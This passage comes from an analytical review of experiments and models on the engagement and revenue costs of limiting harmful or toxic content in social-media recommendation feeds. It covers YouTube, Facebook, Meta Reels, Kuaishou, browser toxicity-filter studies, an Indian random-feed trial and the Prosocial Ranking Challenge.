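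On a network of 40,415 YouTube videos with 202,075 recommendations, replacing 100 recommendations, or about one in 2,000, halved exposure to harmful material while keeping every list at least 95% as relevant as before. This works because a few very popular videos send a large share of viewers towards harmful material, so changing their recommendations affects many viewing paths at once. Under strict relevance limits, Gamine, the method that chose the replacements, often swapped one harmful video for another that was just as harmful but whose own recommendations led to less harmful material.

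Gamine did much worse on a network of news articles, where harmful and harmless items were closely linked and no small set of links carried most of the traffic. The YouTube result is therefore good evidence that a firm should look for such a set, but not that every platform has one. The YouTube harm labels are also coarse, because each video gets its channel's label.

### Better rankers may have less to spare

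Other offline tests have found larger losses of relevance. *First, do no harm*, the proposal to protect users at risk of suicide, re-ranked film recommendations and removed every film labelled harmful from the top ten for users in extreme crisis. NDCG fell 32%, from 0.220 to 0.150, which the paper describes as slight. Only 9.2% of the original top ten was harmful, so most of the loss probably came from the reward for calming films, whose share rose from 53% to 97%. The harmful films were already gone at a vulnerability of 0.56, where NDCG was 0.162, so none of the further fall to 0.150 came from removing them. A penalty on harmful films without the reward for calming ones might have lowered NDCG much less.

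The effect of a constraint also depends on how good the original ranking is. *Trading Engagement for Sustainability* (2026) re-ranks shopping recommendations to favour products with lower carbon emissions. Of the three recommenders tested, the one with the highest engagement usually had less room to cut carbon before quality suffered, possibly because a weak recommender doesn't separate good items from mediocre ones, so swapping them appears to do no harm. Academic tests mostly use much simpler models than large platforms do, so they may understate how much a constraint would reduce recommendation quality in a real feed.

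A recommender also has more room to change its weights for some users than for others. *A Production-Ready RL Framework for Personalized Utility Tuning with Pareto Sweeping* (2026) reports offline tests at Pinterest that varied the weights on two measures of use, one of which was how often people save a post. Changing the weights raised predicted saves by up to 10% among casual users. For core users, only one of the settings improved both measures. Neither measures harm, but if core users see the most advertisements, a constraint may cost the least for the users who bring in the least revenue.

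### Why low cost in a model isn't steady revenue

None of the main results measures revenue, and several don't measure harm in the ordinary sense.

| Source | What stands in for profit | What stands in for harm |
|---|---|---|
| Cen and Shah | Any reward the platform chooses | Differences between paired users' feeds |
| Mladenov and colleagues | How well content matches users' interests | None; the model tracks the loss of providers |
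| Greenwood and colleagues | Similarity between papers' texts | Too little exposure for some papers |
| Borgs and colleagues | Average ratings of film genres | Feeds that leave out whole categories |
| Rolf and colleagues | Logarithm of past views | Predicted chance of promoting a conspiracy theory |
| Coupette and colleagues | Relevance of recommendations | Label of the channel or news outlet |

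Relevance and revenue can move in different directions, as clicks and retention did at YouTube. Users also rated the political tweets picked by Twitter's engagement algorithm lower than those in the chronological feed, so a test that used such ratings to evaluate a harm penalty could show no loss even if time spent on the platform fell. None of these papers shows how much a given loss of relevance reduces time spent or revenue. A 5% loss of relevance would matter little to a firm if it reduced time spent by 0.1%, but much more if it reduced it by 2%.

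The users in these models also can't react in the ways a firm fears most. Gamine's viewers quit at the same rate whatever they see, so halving their exposure to harmful videos cannot reduce their viewing time. Recorded views and ratings show how people responded to what they saw at the time, but not whether they would come back to a different feed.

Creators are nearly as passive in these models. Mladenov and colleagues let them leave, but none of the models lets them change what they make. The cost of a penalty would shrink over time if it led creators to write milder posts that were just as interesting, and it would grow if the most popular creators moved to a rival platform.

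The models also leave out competing platforms. Users who find a constrained feed dull can open another app, and how many do so depends partly on whether that app has the same constraint. A harm cap could therefore cost a firm much more if it acts alone than if its competitors also have to comply.

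## Do limits on low-quality content pay for themselves over time?

A limit that reduces engagement at first can still make a firm money if it brings users back more often. Cunningham argues that the effect on retention depends on what the firm limits. Demoting low-quality content, such as clickbait or spam, often raises retention because fewer users are disappointed, while demoting sensitive content, such as abuse or hyperpartisan politics, often lowers it.

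False political stories should hurt retention because they are false, but many also support readers' prejudices. And a reader who never learns that a story was false has no reason to feel let down.

### Why clicks and retention come apart

Cunningham explains clickbait with a model of two kinds of publisher. Honest publishers run the most interesting headlines they can find among the true ones, while dishonest publishers write whatever they like. Clicking on a true headline is worth $s$ to a reader, where $s$ is how interesting the headline looks, and clicking on a false one is worth nothing. Readers know that some headlines are false but can't tell which, so they discount the exciting ones. Dishonest publishers crowd into whichever headlines still draw the most clicks, until all the headlines they imitate are worth the same to readers on average. If that average is $\kappa$, then

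$$\text{share of headlines that are true}=\frac{\kappa}{s}\qquad\text{for } s>\kappa$$

Headlines whose appeal $s$ is below $\kappa$ are all true. Half are false at $s=2\kappa$, and three quarters are false at $s=4\kappa$. Ranking by clicks can't separate true headlines from false ones, because readers can't tell them apart when they click. If the firm has another way to spot false headlines, such as a website's record, it can remove them. Readers then get the full $s$ from each click, which gives them more reason to return.

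Cunningham also shows how these relationships determine ranking weights. Let $e$ be a post's predicted engagement, $q$ its quality and $r$ its effect on retention, each normally distributed and scaled to have a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of $r$ is

$$E[r\mid e,q]=\frac{(\rho_e-\gamma\rho_q)\,e+(\rho_q-\gamma\rho_e)\,q}{1-\gamma^2}$$

where $\rho_e$ and $\rho_q$ are the correlations of engagement and quality with retention, and $\gamma$ is the correlation between engagement and quality. Take some invented numbers: $\rho_e=0.3$, $\rho_q=0$ and $\gamma=-0.3$. The weight on quality is then about 0.1, although quality has no overall correlation with retention. Better posts are less engaging on average and yet retain users just as well, so of two equally engaging posts, the better one retains more.

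For sensitive content, the answer depends on the size of the penalty. In Cunningham's rough table of correlations, sensitivity is positively related to engagement and unrelated to retention. If those correlations are 0.3 and 0, the formula gives sensitivity a weight of about −0.1, so a small penalty would raise retention. A penalty more than 0.6 times the weight on engagement would push retention below what ranking by engagement alone achieves. Even a tiny penalty would lower retention if sensitivity's correlation with retention were above 0.09. When an experiment finds that demoting sensitive content lowered retention, either the firm demoted too much of it or the content does bring people back, and Cunningham doesn't settle which.

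The losses from limiting low-quality content seem to be small in any case. Cunningham puts the usual effect on retention at around 0.1% or less, whereas platforms often spend about 5% of their total costs on content moderation.

The correlations are less certain than the formula. In 2019 a Facebook data scientist found that low-quality posts had higher predicted engagement. But if a feed already demotes low-quality posts, only the most engaging of them reach anyone, so the pattern would appear among the posts people see even if it didn't exist among all posts. Cunningham could not tell from the leaked document whether the analysis covered all posts or only those people saw. Experiments that change the ranking and track the effects over time are better evidence.

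### What happened at Facebook and YouTube

The best-known experiments are old, and the companies ran them on feeds that have changed a great deal since.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook removes some quality terms for a random group | Impressions up about 0.4% after one month | Lower overall activity after two years |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" or tabloid-style videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout's by three months |
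| YouTube adds watch time to a formula based on clicks (2012) | Views down 20% at once | Higher retention in the long run |
| Facebook sends only the most relevant notifications | Time spent falls | Time spent above the control group's after a year |

Facebook's holdout experiment comes closest to answering the question, because it removed quality terms for a random group of users and tracked them for two years. The terms that mattered most demoted clickbait and "ad farms", websites that exist mainly to show advertisements. After one month, those terms had reduced activity on Facebook. The effect later reversed, but Cunningham and colleagues don't report how much Facebook gained. The result also provides little evidence about abuse or hate, since the terms with the biggest effect targeted content that disappoints its own audience.

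YouTube's tabloid demotion followed the same pattern over a shorter time. In a 2021 post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, YouTube reported that watch time eventually rose 0.5% over two and a half months, about one percentage point above the three-week result. That difference is half the gain in time spent that LinkedIn got from its new ranking model.

The evidence on the 2012 change is weaker. YouTube's post mentions the 20% drop in views but gives no figure for retention, and there is no comparison group because the change applied to the whole site. YouTube adopted watch time to reduce deceptive clickbait, but according to Fortune (2019), critics inside and outside the company said that it rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. In Cunningham's terms, watch time was a better way to detect low-quality content, but sensitive content did well under it because people kept watching.

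Reversals like these also happen in search. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, users put more effort into rewording their queries, which looks like higher engagement. Then they gradually came back less often.

### Two weeks is often too short

*Evaluating for the Long Term*, by Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), summarises a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. The participants estimated that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on daily active users has a half-life of about a month, meaning that it takes a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the share visible after $t$ days is

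$$1-2^{-t/30}$$

After 14 days, the effect has reached 28% of its final size. Detecting it at that point takes about 13 times as many users as detecting the full effect, so a two-week test can easily miss a gain in retention.

It can also get the sign wrong. Suppose demoting clickbait immediately cuts the time each user spends by 0.4% and slowly raises the number of daily users by 1%. These percentages are invented, but the half-life is from the workshop.

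| Day | Time per user | Daily users | Total time spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | −0.4% | +0.15% | −0.25% |
| 14 | −0.4% | +0.28% | −0.12% |
| 30 | −0.4% | +0.50% | +0.10% |
| 60 | −0.4% | +0.75% | +0.35% |

A team would drop this change if it decided after two weeks but launch it if it waited a month. Most industry experiments run for two weeks or less, according to a survey of 13 organisations that Sigerson and colleagues cite.

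Reversals are still rare. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision at two weeks would have matched the decision at two months 95% of the time. Microsoft researchers looked for an experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other, and found none. The workshop participants thought that published work exaggerates the problem because reversals make interesting stories. But they named three kinds of change where reversals are more common: aggressive charging in games, some pricing experiments, and changes to content quality or relevance signals. Short-term results are therefore a less reliable guide to the long-term effects of limits on low-quality content than to those of most product changes.

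The Netflix figure is also only partly reassuring. Netflix sells subscriptions and doesn't depend on a feed of strangers' posts, and two months is much shorter than the two years of Facebook's holdout. Sigerson and colleagues point out that teams usually stop tests that are clearly going badly, so firms have much less long-run evidence about changes that start with a loss. If a team stops testing a demotion in the second week, it won't see a recovery that would have come in the third month.

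The effect of a change can shrink over time. When Pinterest tested notification badges, the effect on daily active users fell from 7% to 2.5%. A firm therefore can't estimate a long-term effect just by scaling up a two-week result.

### Recent tests with surveys

Newer systems try to avoid the wait by predicting how users would answer survey questions about each video. In Cunningham and colleagues' 2024 write-up of their workshop, several platforms reported that at least one of their survey predictions correlated with long-term retention, though others did not. The group knew of no clear public evidence at the time, but three tests published in 2026 provide some.

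In January, Meta described a model that predicts how well a video on Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, matches a viewer's interests. The system modestly boosts videos with high predicted matches and demotes those with low ones. Meta tested it on more than 10 million users.

Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Retentive Relevance*, describe another Meta system, which predicts how users would answer a different question: how likely are you to return to the platform to view more posts like this? They first collected 63,708 answers in 18 countries and found that using them raised the accuracy of predicting who would come back the next day from 78% to 83%. Asking whether a video was worth the viewer's time, or whether it matched their interests, didn't measurably improve the prediction.

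The ranking system uses the predicted probability of a positive answer, $\hat p$, to adjust each video's score:

$$\text{adjustment}=\begin{cases}+\alpha & \hat p>0.76\\ 0 & 0.38\le\hat p\le0.76\\ -\beta\,(0.38-\hat p) & \hat p<0.38\end{cases}$$

The bottom-line penalty starts when a video's predicted rating falls below a threshold, and it grows as the prediction drops further. Bakhshi and colleagues set the threshold so that about 60% of the videos below it would get a negative answer. Leaving out neutral answers, roughly 40% of demotions therefore affect videos the viewer would have rated positively.

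The third test comes from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. In *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) trained the company's ranking model on answers to the question "Are you satisfied with this video?" Kuaishou shows the question on about 0.5% of views, and users answer it fewer than 2% of those times, so the model learns from less than one answer per 10,000 views. The team tested the model in two parts of the service, so the figures below come in pairs.

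| Test | Length | Use of the platform | Viewers' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Reels | Not given | Engagement +5.2%; retention up, no figure | Low survey ratings −6.84% |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | 14 days | Sessions per user +0.030% | Reported content −1.36%; "not interested" −2.6% |
| Li and colleagues, Kuaishou | 7 days | Retention measure +0.042% and +0.043%; time in app +0.40% and +0.34% | "Dissatisfied" answers −0.65% and −1.13% |

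In all three, complaints fell and usage rose. The retention gains are tiny, but a large platform would still want them. For a firm with revenue of $100 billion a year, a lasting 0.03% rise in revenue would be worth $30 million a year. The margin of error on the 0.030% gain is 0.026 percentage points, so the true figure could be close to zero or nearly double. Bakhshi and colleagues say that their results don't establish longer-run effects.

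These tests are also weaker evidence about limits than they seem, because each system promotes liked videos as well as demoting disliked ones. The promotions could have produced the entire gain in sessions, while the demotions had no effect on sessions or even slightly reduced them. Separating the two effects would require a test with a third group that gets only the demotions, and none of the three reports one.

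All three sets of results come from the companies that built the systems, and engineers seldom write papers about a ranking change that lost users. Bakhshi and colleagues' results table lists only the statistically significant changes. So these papers are good evidence that such gains are possible, but they don't show how often firms that try this succeed.

### When viewers are satisfied and others are harmed

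A test at TikTok partly contradicts the rule that limiting sensitive content reduces retention. *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a survey in which viewers say whether a video is appropriate for TikTok and, if not, whether it is sexual, hateful, violent or objectionable for some other reason. A model predicts these answers, and the ranking formula includes the predictions. An improved version of the model cut dislikes by 0.81% and the share of survey answers in which viewers called a video sexual by 0.70%. In a long-term test, retention rose by 0.01%.

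Yu and colleagues give no margin of error for that 0.01%, or the length of the test, so the safest reading is that retention didn't fall noticeably. The test also compared a better prediction model with a worse one, not a penalty with no penalty. With better predictions, a platform can demote more of the videos that bother a particular viewer and fewer of those that don't, which should do little harm to its business. Demoting sensitive content that viewers enjoy does more harm, and experiments that hide toxic posts from everyone test that effect more directly.

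YouTube disputed in a 2021 post that such content is especially engaging. The post covers "borderline" videos, such as conspiracy theories and false cures, that come close to breaking YouTube's rules. YouTube began demoting these videos in 2019, and their watch time from recommendations to non-subscribers fell by 70% in the US. The post doesn't report the effect on total watch time. It says flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos that say the Earth is round, but that average includes the many uploads that nobody would watch anyway, and YouTube was already demoting flat-earth videos. Mark Zuckerberg, by contrast, wrote in 2018 that people on Facebook engage more with content as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they say afterwards that they don't like it.

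YouTube has a financial argument for demoting borderline videos. Many advertisers refuse to appear next to them, so an hour spent watching them earns less than an hour spent watching other videos. Demoting them could therefore reduce watch time a little without reducing revenue.

YouTube acknowledges that satisfaction surveys aren't enough to decide what to demote. Someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, but YouTube still doesn't want to recommend it. In Cunningham's experience, people often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". Using predicted "worth your time" answers did reduce views of misinformation in Facebook's 2020 test, but a firm can't count on that result.

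In Meta's Reels results, low survey ratings fell by 6.84%, while violations of Meta's content rules fell by 0.34%, about a twentieth as much. The two measures aren't directly comparable, and a rule violation isn't the same as harm to other people. Still, a firm that made only the changes its viewers reward would mostly remove videos that bore or annoy them, not ones that harm other people.

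## What does a platform lose when toxic content is hidden?

Platforms publish little about what happens when they demote toxic posts that hold people's attention. Outside researchers don't control a platform's ranking, but they can change what appears in a user's browser, and an experiment that did this provides the most direct estimate of the loss.

### A filter in the browser

*Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on 742 people, recruited in July 2022 mainly through Twitter advertisements aimed at US adults on desktop computers. They all installed a browser extension after being told only that it might improve their experience of Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For the first two weeks, the extension just recorded what they did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text from 391 of them, chosen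 at random.

Whenever a page loaded, the extension sent each post, comment and reply to a server, where Unitary's toxicity classifier scored it. The extension hid anything that scored above 0.3, a strict cutoff compared with the usual 0.7. This usually took less than half a second, and the content below moved up to fill the gap. The filter hid 6.6% of what the platforms sent and cut the average toxicity of what people saw by 73%. The platforms' algorithms did not adjust to the filter, and the posts they sent to the two groups stayed equally toxic throughout.

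People spent less time on Facebook and YouTube with the filter on. They would have stayed longer if toxic comments drove most users away, as the usual definition of toxicity implies.

| Per user per day | Average | Change with filter | Change in % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook: minutes | 14.3 | −1.3 | −9% |
| Facebook: posts and comments | 71 | −16.5 | −23% |
| Facebook: advertisements | 8.6 | −2.3 | −27% |
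| Twitter: minutes | 23.8 | −0.4 | −1% (could be chance) |
| Twitter: advertisements | 9.8 | −0.6 | −6% (borderline) |
| YouTube: minutes | 9.0 | −0.6 | −7% |
| 38 other social sites: minutes | 8.3 | +1.8 | +22% |

The counts of posts and advertisements include those the extension hid, so the drops come from people scrolling less. A combined index of engagement, covering time, visits, content, reactions, posts, advertisements and clicks, fell by 0.054 SD. A narrower index, which the team defined before the experiment, fell by 0.032 SD. The loss was larger among people whose feeds were initially more toxic than the median.

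In percentage terms, the number of advertisements people saw on Facebook fell three times as much as the time they spent there, because Facebook places advertisements between feed posts and people went through 25% fewer posts. A test that measured only time spent would therefore have understated the loss of revenue. At the 2022 price of $6.72 per thousand views, the missing advertisements were worth about 65 cents per Facebook user over the six weeks. On Twitter, where the price was $1.74, they were worth about 4 cents.

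People's own posts and comments also became less toxic, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, even though the extension didn't alter what they wrote. A platform that filtered everyone's feed would therefore probably have less toxic material to hide after a while. The experiment can't show how this would affect engagement, because nearly everyone else on the platforms was posting as before.

### How far can the numbers be trusted?

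Cunningham found the 2023 version of these results odd. The effect seemed too large for the amount of content removed, its development over time looked weak, and Cunningham found it hard to follow the argument that people dropping out of the study had not caused it.

The first objection still applies to the 2025 figures. On Facebook, the extension hid about 3.6 posts and comments per person per day, and people missed a further 16.5, more than four for every one hidden. Only 30% of the missed items were comments, so the loss of long arguments that abusive posts might have started could explain only part of the drop. The rest were ordinary feed posts, and to account for those, the filter would have to make people stop scrolling much sooner.

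The results have also changed between drafts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reported in January 2023 that 836 users viewed 23% less content on Facebook but spent no less time there. The 2025 version reports the same 23% drop in content viewed, but with a sample of 742 users and a 9% fall in time on Facebook. Recorded hours of use rose from 20,000 to 30,000 despite the smaller sample, so the team presumably changed how it measured time. It reports that the newer result holds whether it ends a visit after one minute of inactivity or after ten. Beknazar-Yuzbashev's dissertation, *Essays on Economics of Media* (2025), puts the fall in Facebook time at roughly ten percent. The abstract of the paper's May 2026 revision keeps the direction of all the main findings but gives no figures.

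The later version is more convincing on attrition. The extension couldn't detect uninstalls, so the team counted people as having left if they showed no activity from the last day onwards. By that measure, 91% of the filtered group and 87.5% of the control group stayed to the end, a difference that could be due to chance. Neither people's social media use nor the toxicity of their feeds before the filter predicted who left. The overall result also held when the team included people who left during the last two weeks. The effect was stable from week to week.

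The main analysis treats the data as a long series of days and does not allow for the similarity between one person's days. When the team did allow for it, as is more common when researchers randomise by person, the Facebook effect stayed significant at the 5% level, but the effect across all platforms was significant only at the 10% level. One side result also looks suspicious. Filtered users posted 31% less and reposted 61% less from the Twitter app on their phones, where there was no filter, while their likes, posts and reposts on the filtered desktop site did not measurably change. The team takes this as evidence that people did not switch to their phones, but it could equally be noise, since Twitter supplied phone data for only some of the days.

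The control group had no posts hidden, so some of the effect could come from removing posts the algorithm had picked, whether or not they were toxic. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues reply that an earlier experiment reduced like-minded content on Facebook without changing time spent, and that their filter barely altered the mix of topics in people's feeds. A comparison group with randomly hidden posts would have addressed this concern better.

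### Curiosity without enjoyment

The same team's second experiment avoids this problem because it involved no feed. They asked 4,120 US adults to transcribe two posts as practice for a paid task. The first post was harmless and the same for everyone. The second was either toxic or a milder version of the same sentence. In one pair, the toxic post professed hatred of Black people, and the milder one hatred of Mondays. In the other, the toxic post insulted the reader with a swear word, and the milder one politely said the reader was misguided. Participants could open a link below the post to see three comments, but doing so took time and earned them nothing.

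About 34% opened the comments. Toxicity raised that share by 6.1 percentage points, or 18%. The increase was 9.4 points for the hateful post and 2.8 points for the swearing, though the 2.8-point increase could be due to chance.

The team then asked how much money people would want for transcribing 100 such posts. Those who saw the hateful version asked for 62 cents more than the control group, on an average of $13.61, and rated the posts less entertaining (24 out of 100, against 35). Those who saw the swearing asked for no more than the control group and rated the posts slightly more entertaining. The 62-cent difference is weak evidence because it was no longer significant among participants who passed every comprehension check. But there was no sign that people would pay, or accept less money, to see the posts that got them to click.

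This supports the idea that hostility makes people curious, though opening three comments once is very different from spending 9% more time on Facebook. It also shows why a fall in engagement doesn't prove that users are worse off. In *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media*, by Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, harmful content can be profitable if it goes together with more time on the platform. Someone may wish they had never seen an abusive post and still stay for ten minutes to answer it. A platform funded by advertising earns money from those ten minutes, but one funded by subscriptions loses money by showing the post because the user will pay less for the service, at least if the number of other users doesn't matter.

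### Are users better off with the filter?

A newer experiment suggests they may not be. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, ran a similar six-week filter on Facebook, X and Reddit, once during the 2024 US election campaign and once in the summer of 2025. The filter cut the toxic share of what people saw from 7.75% to 0.05%. This time, the researchers hid posts at random for half of the control group, at about the same rate as in the filtered group.

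Symptoms of anxiety and depression, measured with standard questionnaires, rose by 0.15 SD in the filtered group. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of either rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding posts at random had no measurable effect, so the cause was probably the toxicity of the hidden posts rather than the gaps in the feed. Loneliness also rose by 0.34 SD, although that figure comes only from the second round of the experiment.

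The team's explanation is that toxic posts often come from people users know or from their own political side, so hiding these posts keeps users from seeing what those people are talking about. In line with this, the effect was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but close to zero on Reddit, where people gather more around topics than acquaintances. It was also larger for people who saw more posts from peers.

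One surprising result from 664 people isn't enough to overturn the case for demoting abuse. Another 730 people enrolled but are missing from the main analysis, though the filter does not seem to have affected who dropped out. The 2022 experiment found no effect on well-being, but only about half of its participants answered the well-being survey. Neither experiment measured the harm to the people whom toxic posts attack, which is the main reason for a penalty. Still, a firm can't assume that its users will feel better when it gives up engagement to hide toxic posts. The team suggests covering toxic posts with a warning that users can tap through, or treating posts by friends more leniently than posts by influencers and institutions. Both would probably lose less engagement than hiding every toxic post.

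This experiment doesn't show how much usage fell. The filter started as soon as people joined, so there was no earlier activity to compare with, and the team did not study engagement. Otherwise, the randomly filtered group could have settled the doubt about the 2022 results.

### Replacing the whole feed with random posts

A much larger experiment in India also found that toxicity and usage fell together, but it changed far more than toxicity. Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, worked with an Indian video and image platform of about 200 million users, which the paper calls TipTop. From February 2023, about 2 million randomly chosen users got posts drawn at random from everything in their language, while 6 million stayed on the normal ranking algorithm. The analysis covers 231,814 active users of the Hindi version. (Kalra's November 2024 draft gives 5 million users instead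 of 8 million, with the same main results. The abstract of a February 2026 talk, Kalra's *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, keeps the 8 million.)

In the first month, users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts, about 14 instead of 19. Their total time on the platform fell by 35%, from around 7 hours to 4.5. The number of posts they viewed fell by only 14%, from 247 to 212, so they spent about a quarter less time on each post.

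Much of the fall in toxic views came from people using the platform less. A 14% drop in views of every kind of post would account for about half of the fall. The effect also depended on how toxic a user's feed was before the experiment. The fifth of users with the most toxic feeds saw 49% fewer toxic posts and viewed 23% fewer posts overall. The fifth with the least toxic feeds did not use the platform less. They saw 13 toxic posts instead of 10, because a random feed is more toxic than the one the algorithm had been choosing for them.

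People shared 20% fewer toxic posts, a smaller drop than in the number they saw. They were 18% more likely to share each toxic post they viewed. Kalra concludes that sharing depends mostly on people's existing tastes. Surveys of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the two groups.

Like the tests of chronological feeds, this experiment doesn't measure how much a platform would lose from a harm penalty alone. The random feed also took away the greetings and devotional images that each user liked, which presumably accounts for most of the 35%.

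Kalra's estimate of the money lost is also unreliable. Giving every user a random feed would have lost TipTop about 4 million rupees ($48,000) in the first month, at its price of 0.55 rupees per thousand advertisement views. That is 0.02 rupees per user for five fewer toxic posts each, or about 250 fewer toxic posts per rupee. The paper's figure is 2.5, which doesn't fit its own inputs. The estimate also appears to be based on the number of posts viewed. If advertising falls in line with time spent on the platform instead, the loss would be about two and a half times as large.

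### What the model says about targeted changes

TipTop did not want to single out toxic posts, for fear of seeming partisan, so Kalra uses a model to ask what would have happened if it had. Let $q$ be the toxic share of a user's feed, $p$ the share that matches the user's taste, and $s$ the toxic share of what the user passes on. In the model,

$$s=q^{\theta}\,p^{1-\theta}$$

where $\theta$ measures how far the feed influences sharing. Kalra estimates that a 1% cut in exposure lowers toxic sharing by 0.16%, so $\theta$ is about 0.16. Halving the toxic share of someone's feed would therefore reduce the toxic share of what they pass on by only about 10%.

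The number of posts a user views, $N$, depends on how far the feed is from the user's taste:

$$N=A-B\left(\ln\frac{q}{p}\right)^2$$

where $A$ and $B$ are positive constants. The platform gets the most views by setting $q=p$, which means giving each user exactly as much toxic content as they like. Because the mismatch is squared, small departures lose very little. Cutting the toxic share by 10% loses about one forty-third as many views as cutting it by half.

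That is encouraging for a mild penalty, but it follows from the shape of the formula and wasn't tested in the experiment, where nobody got a feed with only the toxic posts reduced. Kalra's simulations suggest that diversifying the feeds of the users keenest on toxic posts would barely change their behaviour. Mixing random and personalised posts could reduce the spread of toxic content with less risk of driving users away. The platform could easily try this, since it already puts a few random posts into normal feeds to learn what people like.

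### Users who leave, and users who come back

In both experiments, some of the lost time went to competitors. With the browser filter, people spent 2.3 fewer minutes a day on the three filtered platforms together and 1.8 more on the 38 other sites, nearly all of it on social media such as Reddit rather than messaging apps. By these estimates, rivals gained about 80% of the time the filtered platforms lost, though the margin of error is wide. In India, the users with the most toxic feeds reported spending more time on other platforms after the experiment.

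A firm therefore probably loses more by filtering alone than it would if its rivals had to filter too, and ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) suggests that platforms may moderate too little as a result. It is less clear that the people who leave end up somewhere worse. Rizzi and Stalinski (2025), in *Toxic Content and Engagement*, warn that regulation pushes users towards less regulated spaces. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues report that, in the browser filter data, the extra time did not go to more toxic sites.

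Toxic posts can also drive people away from a platform, especially the people they attack. In an earlier experiment on Twitter, Jiménez-Durán found that reporting hateful posts increased activity among the people those posts had attacked. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite this work as evidence that sanctioning reported content can increase engagement.

The two findings are consistent if bystanders linger over abuse while its targets withdraw. Suppose hiding an abusive reply leads a thousand bystanders to each spend one second less on the platform. The platform loses about 17 minutes, which it recovers if the target stays for one more evening. An experiment that filters abuse in a few hundred people's browsers mostly measures the effect on bystanders. A platform that demoted abuse for everyone would see both effects, so its loss could be smaller than the browser experiment implies. A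 platform could also, more cynically, leave toxic posts up for bystanders and act only on those that someone reports.

### How large is the loss, and would advertisers make up for it?

The margin of error runs from about 4% to 15% for the 9% fall in Facebook time, and from 17% to 36% for the 27% fall in advertisements. Even the lower ends look high next to other evidence. When Meta removed engagement ranking entirely in 2020, time on Facebook fell by 20%, and hiding one post in twenty seems unlikely to have nearly half that effect. Cunningham's figure for the usual effect of limiting content, 0.1% or less, is far smaller, but it refers to how many people return, not how long they stay.

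There is good evidence that hiding toxic posts loses a platform some engagement, but little good evidence on how much. The 2022 filter was also stricter than most penalties would be, because it hid every post above a low toxicity threshold, regardless of the post's value to the platform. Most participants in that experiment were also heavy desktop users. A penalty that moves only the worst posts down should lose less engagement. Experiments that reorder feeds instead of hiding posts, such as the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, come closer to testing that.

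Revenue also depends on what advertisers pay. Facebook would need its price per view to rise by 37% to make up for 27% fewer advertisement views. Twitter would need a rise of 6%. The browser experiment couldn't test whether prices would change, because 391 people are too few to affect advertisers' bids. Prices might rise a little because a platform-wide filter would leave fewer advertising slots to bid for. A platform could also show more advertisements per post, but Beknazar-Yuzbashev finds that this makes people use the platform less.

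Whether advertisers would pay more for a cleaner feed is unknown. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, many advertisers complained about the content next to their ads, and the average price per thousand views fell from $1.75 to $0.68 in 2023, then rose to $2.23 by 2024. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suspect from this that advertisers react only weakly to toxicity, though they acknowledge there is no causal evidence. So much else changed at Twitter in those two years that the price changes are consistent with almost any response to toxicity. They also cite research showing that advertisers often don't know when their ads run next to misinformation. If the same is true of toxic posts, a platform that cleans up its feed would have to prove it to advertisers before it could charge them more.

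## Can feeds be reordered to reduce polarisation without losing usage?

A platform can make its feed less hostile without hiding posts, by moving hostile ones down or showing something else in their place. The largest independent test of this began as a competition in which researchers submitted alternative feed algorithms and a panel of experts judged them. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports on five algorithms that the team ran on Facebook, X and Reddit for about six months around the 2024 US presidential election. Three came from the competition and the team chose the other two. Polarisation fell slightly. The paper's subtitle says this came "without Sacrificing Engagement", but whether usage held up depends on the platform.

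The team measured affective polarisation, the dislike of the other party and its supporters. Researchers usually measure this with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party's voters from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Participants in this study rated their own side about 40 degrees warmer than the other on average. The team's index combines that gap with a similar gap in how comfortable they were having friends from each party.

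### How the five rankers chose posts

Participants installed a desktop browser extension. When they opened a feed, the extension sent the first batch of posts (50 on X and Reddit, up to 45 on Facebook) to the team's server, which sent back a new version. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back unchanged, so everyone had the same delay. Of the 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and make up the sample.

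Two of the rankers only changed the order of posts and comments, using experimental scores from Perspective API. Uprank Bridging sorted by the average of six traits: reasoning, personal stories, shared interests, compassion, respect and curiosity. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic sorted by

$$\text{score}=b-\tfrac12 m-\tfrac12 t$$

where $b$ is the same average, $m$ covers rhetoric such as fearmongering, stereotyping and moral outrage, and $t$ covers toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on identity. Suppose a heartfelt but furious post has $b=0.6$, $m=0.6$ and $t=0.4$, and a calmer one has $b=0.5$, $m=0.1$ and $t=0.1$. The first ranker puts the furious post on top. The second scores it 0.1 and the calm one 0.4, and reverses the order.

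Neither formula includes predicted engagement. The rankers moved posts an average of about 15 places in a list of 50, or 30% of its length. Random shuffling would move them about 33%, so the rankers discarded most of the platform's ordering, although the platform had still picked the 50 posts.

The other three rankers brought in posts from outside the user's feed:

- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political 20% of posts with ones that GPT-4o had rated as ideologically surprising, such as a Republican politician supporting a Democrat. It filtered out outrage-bait, conspiracy theories and strongly partisan posts.
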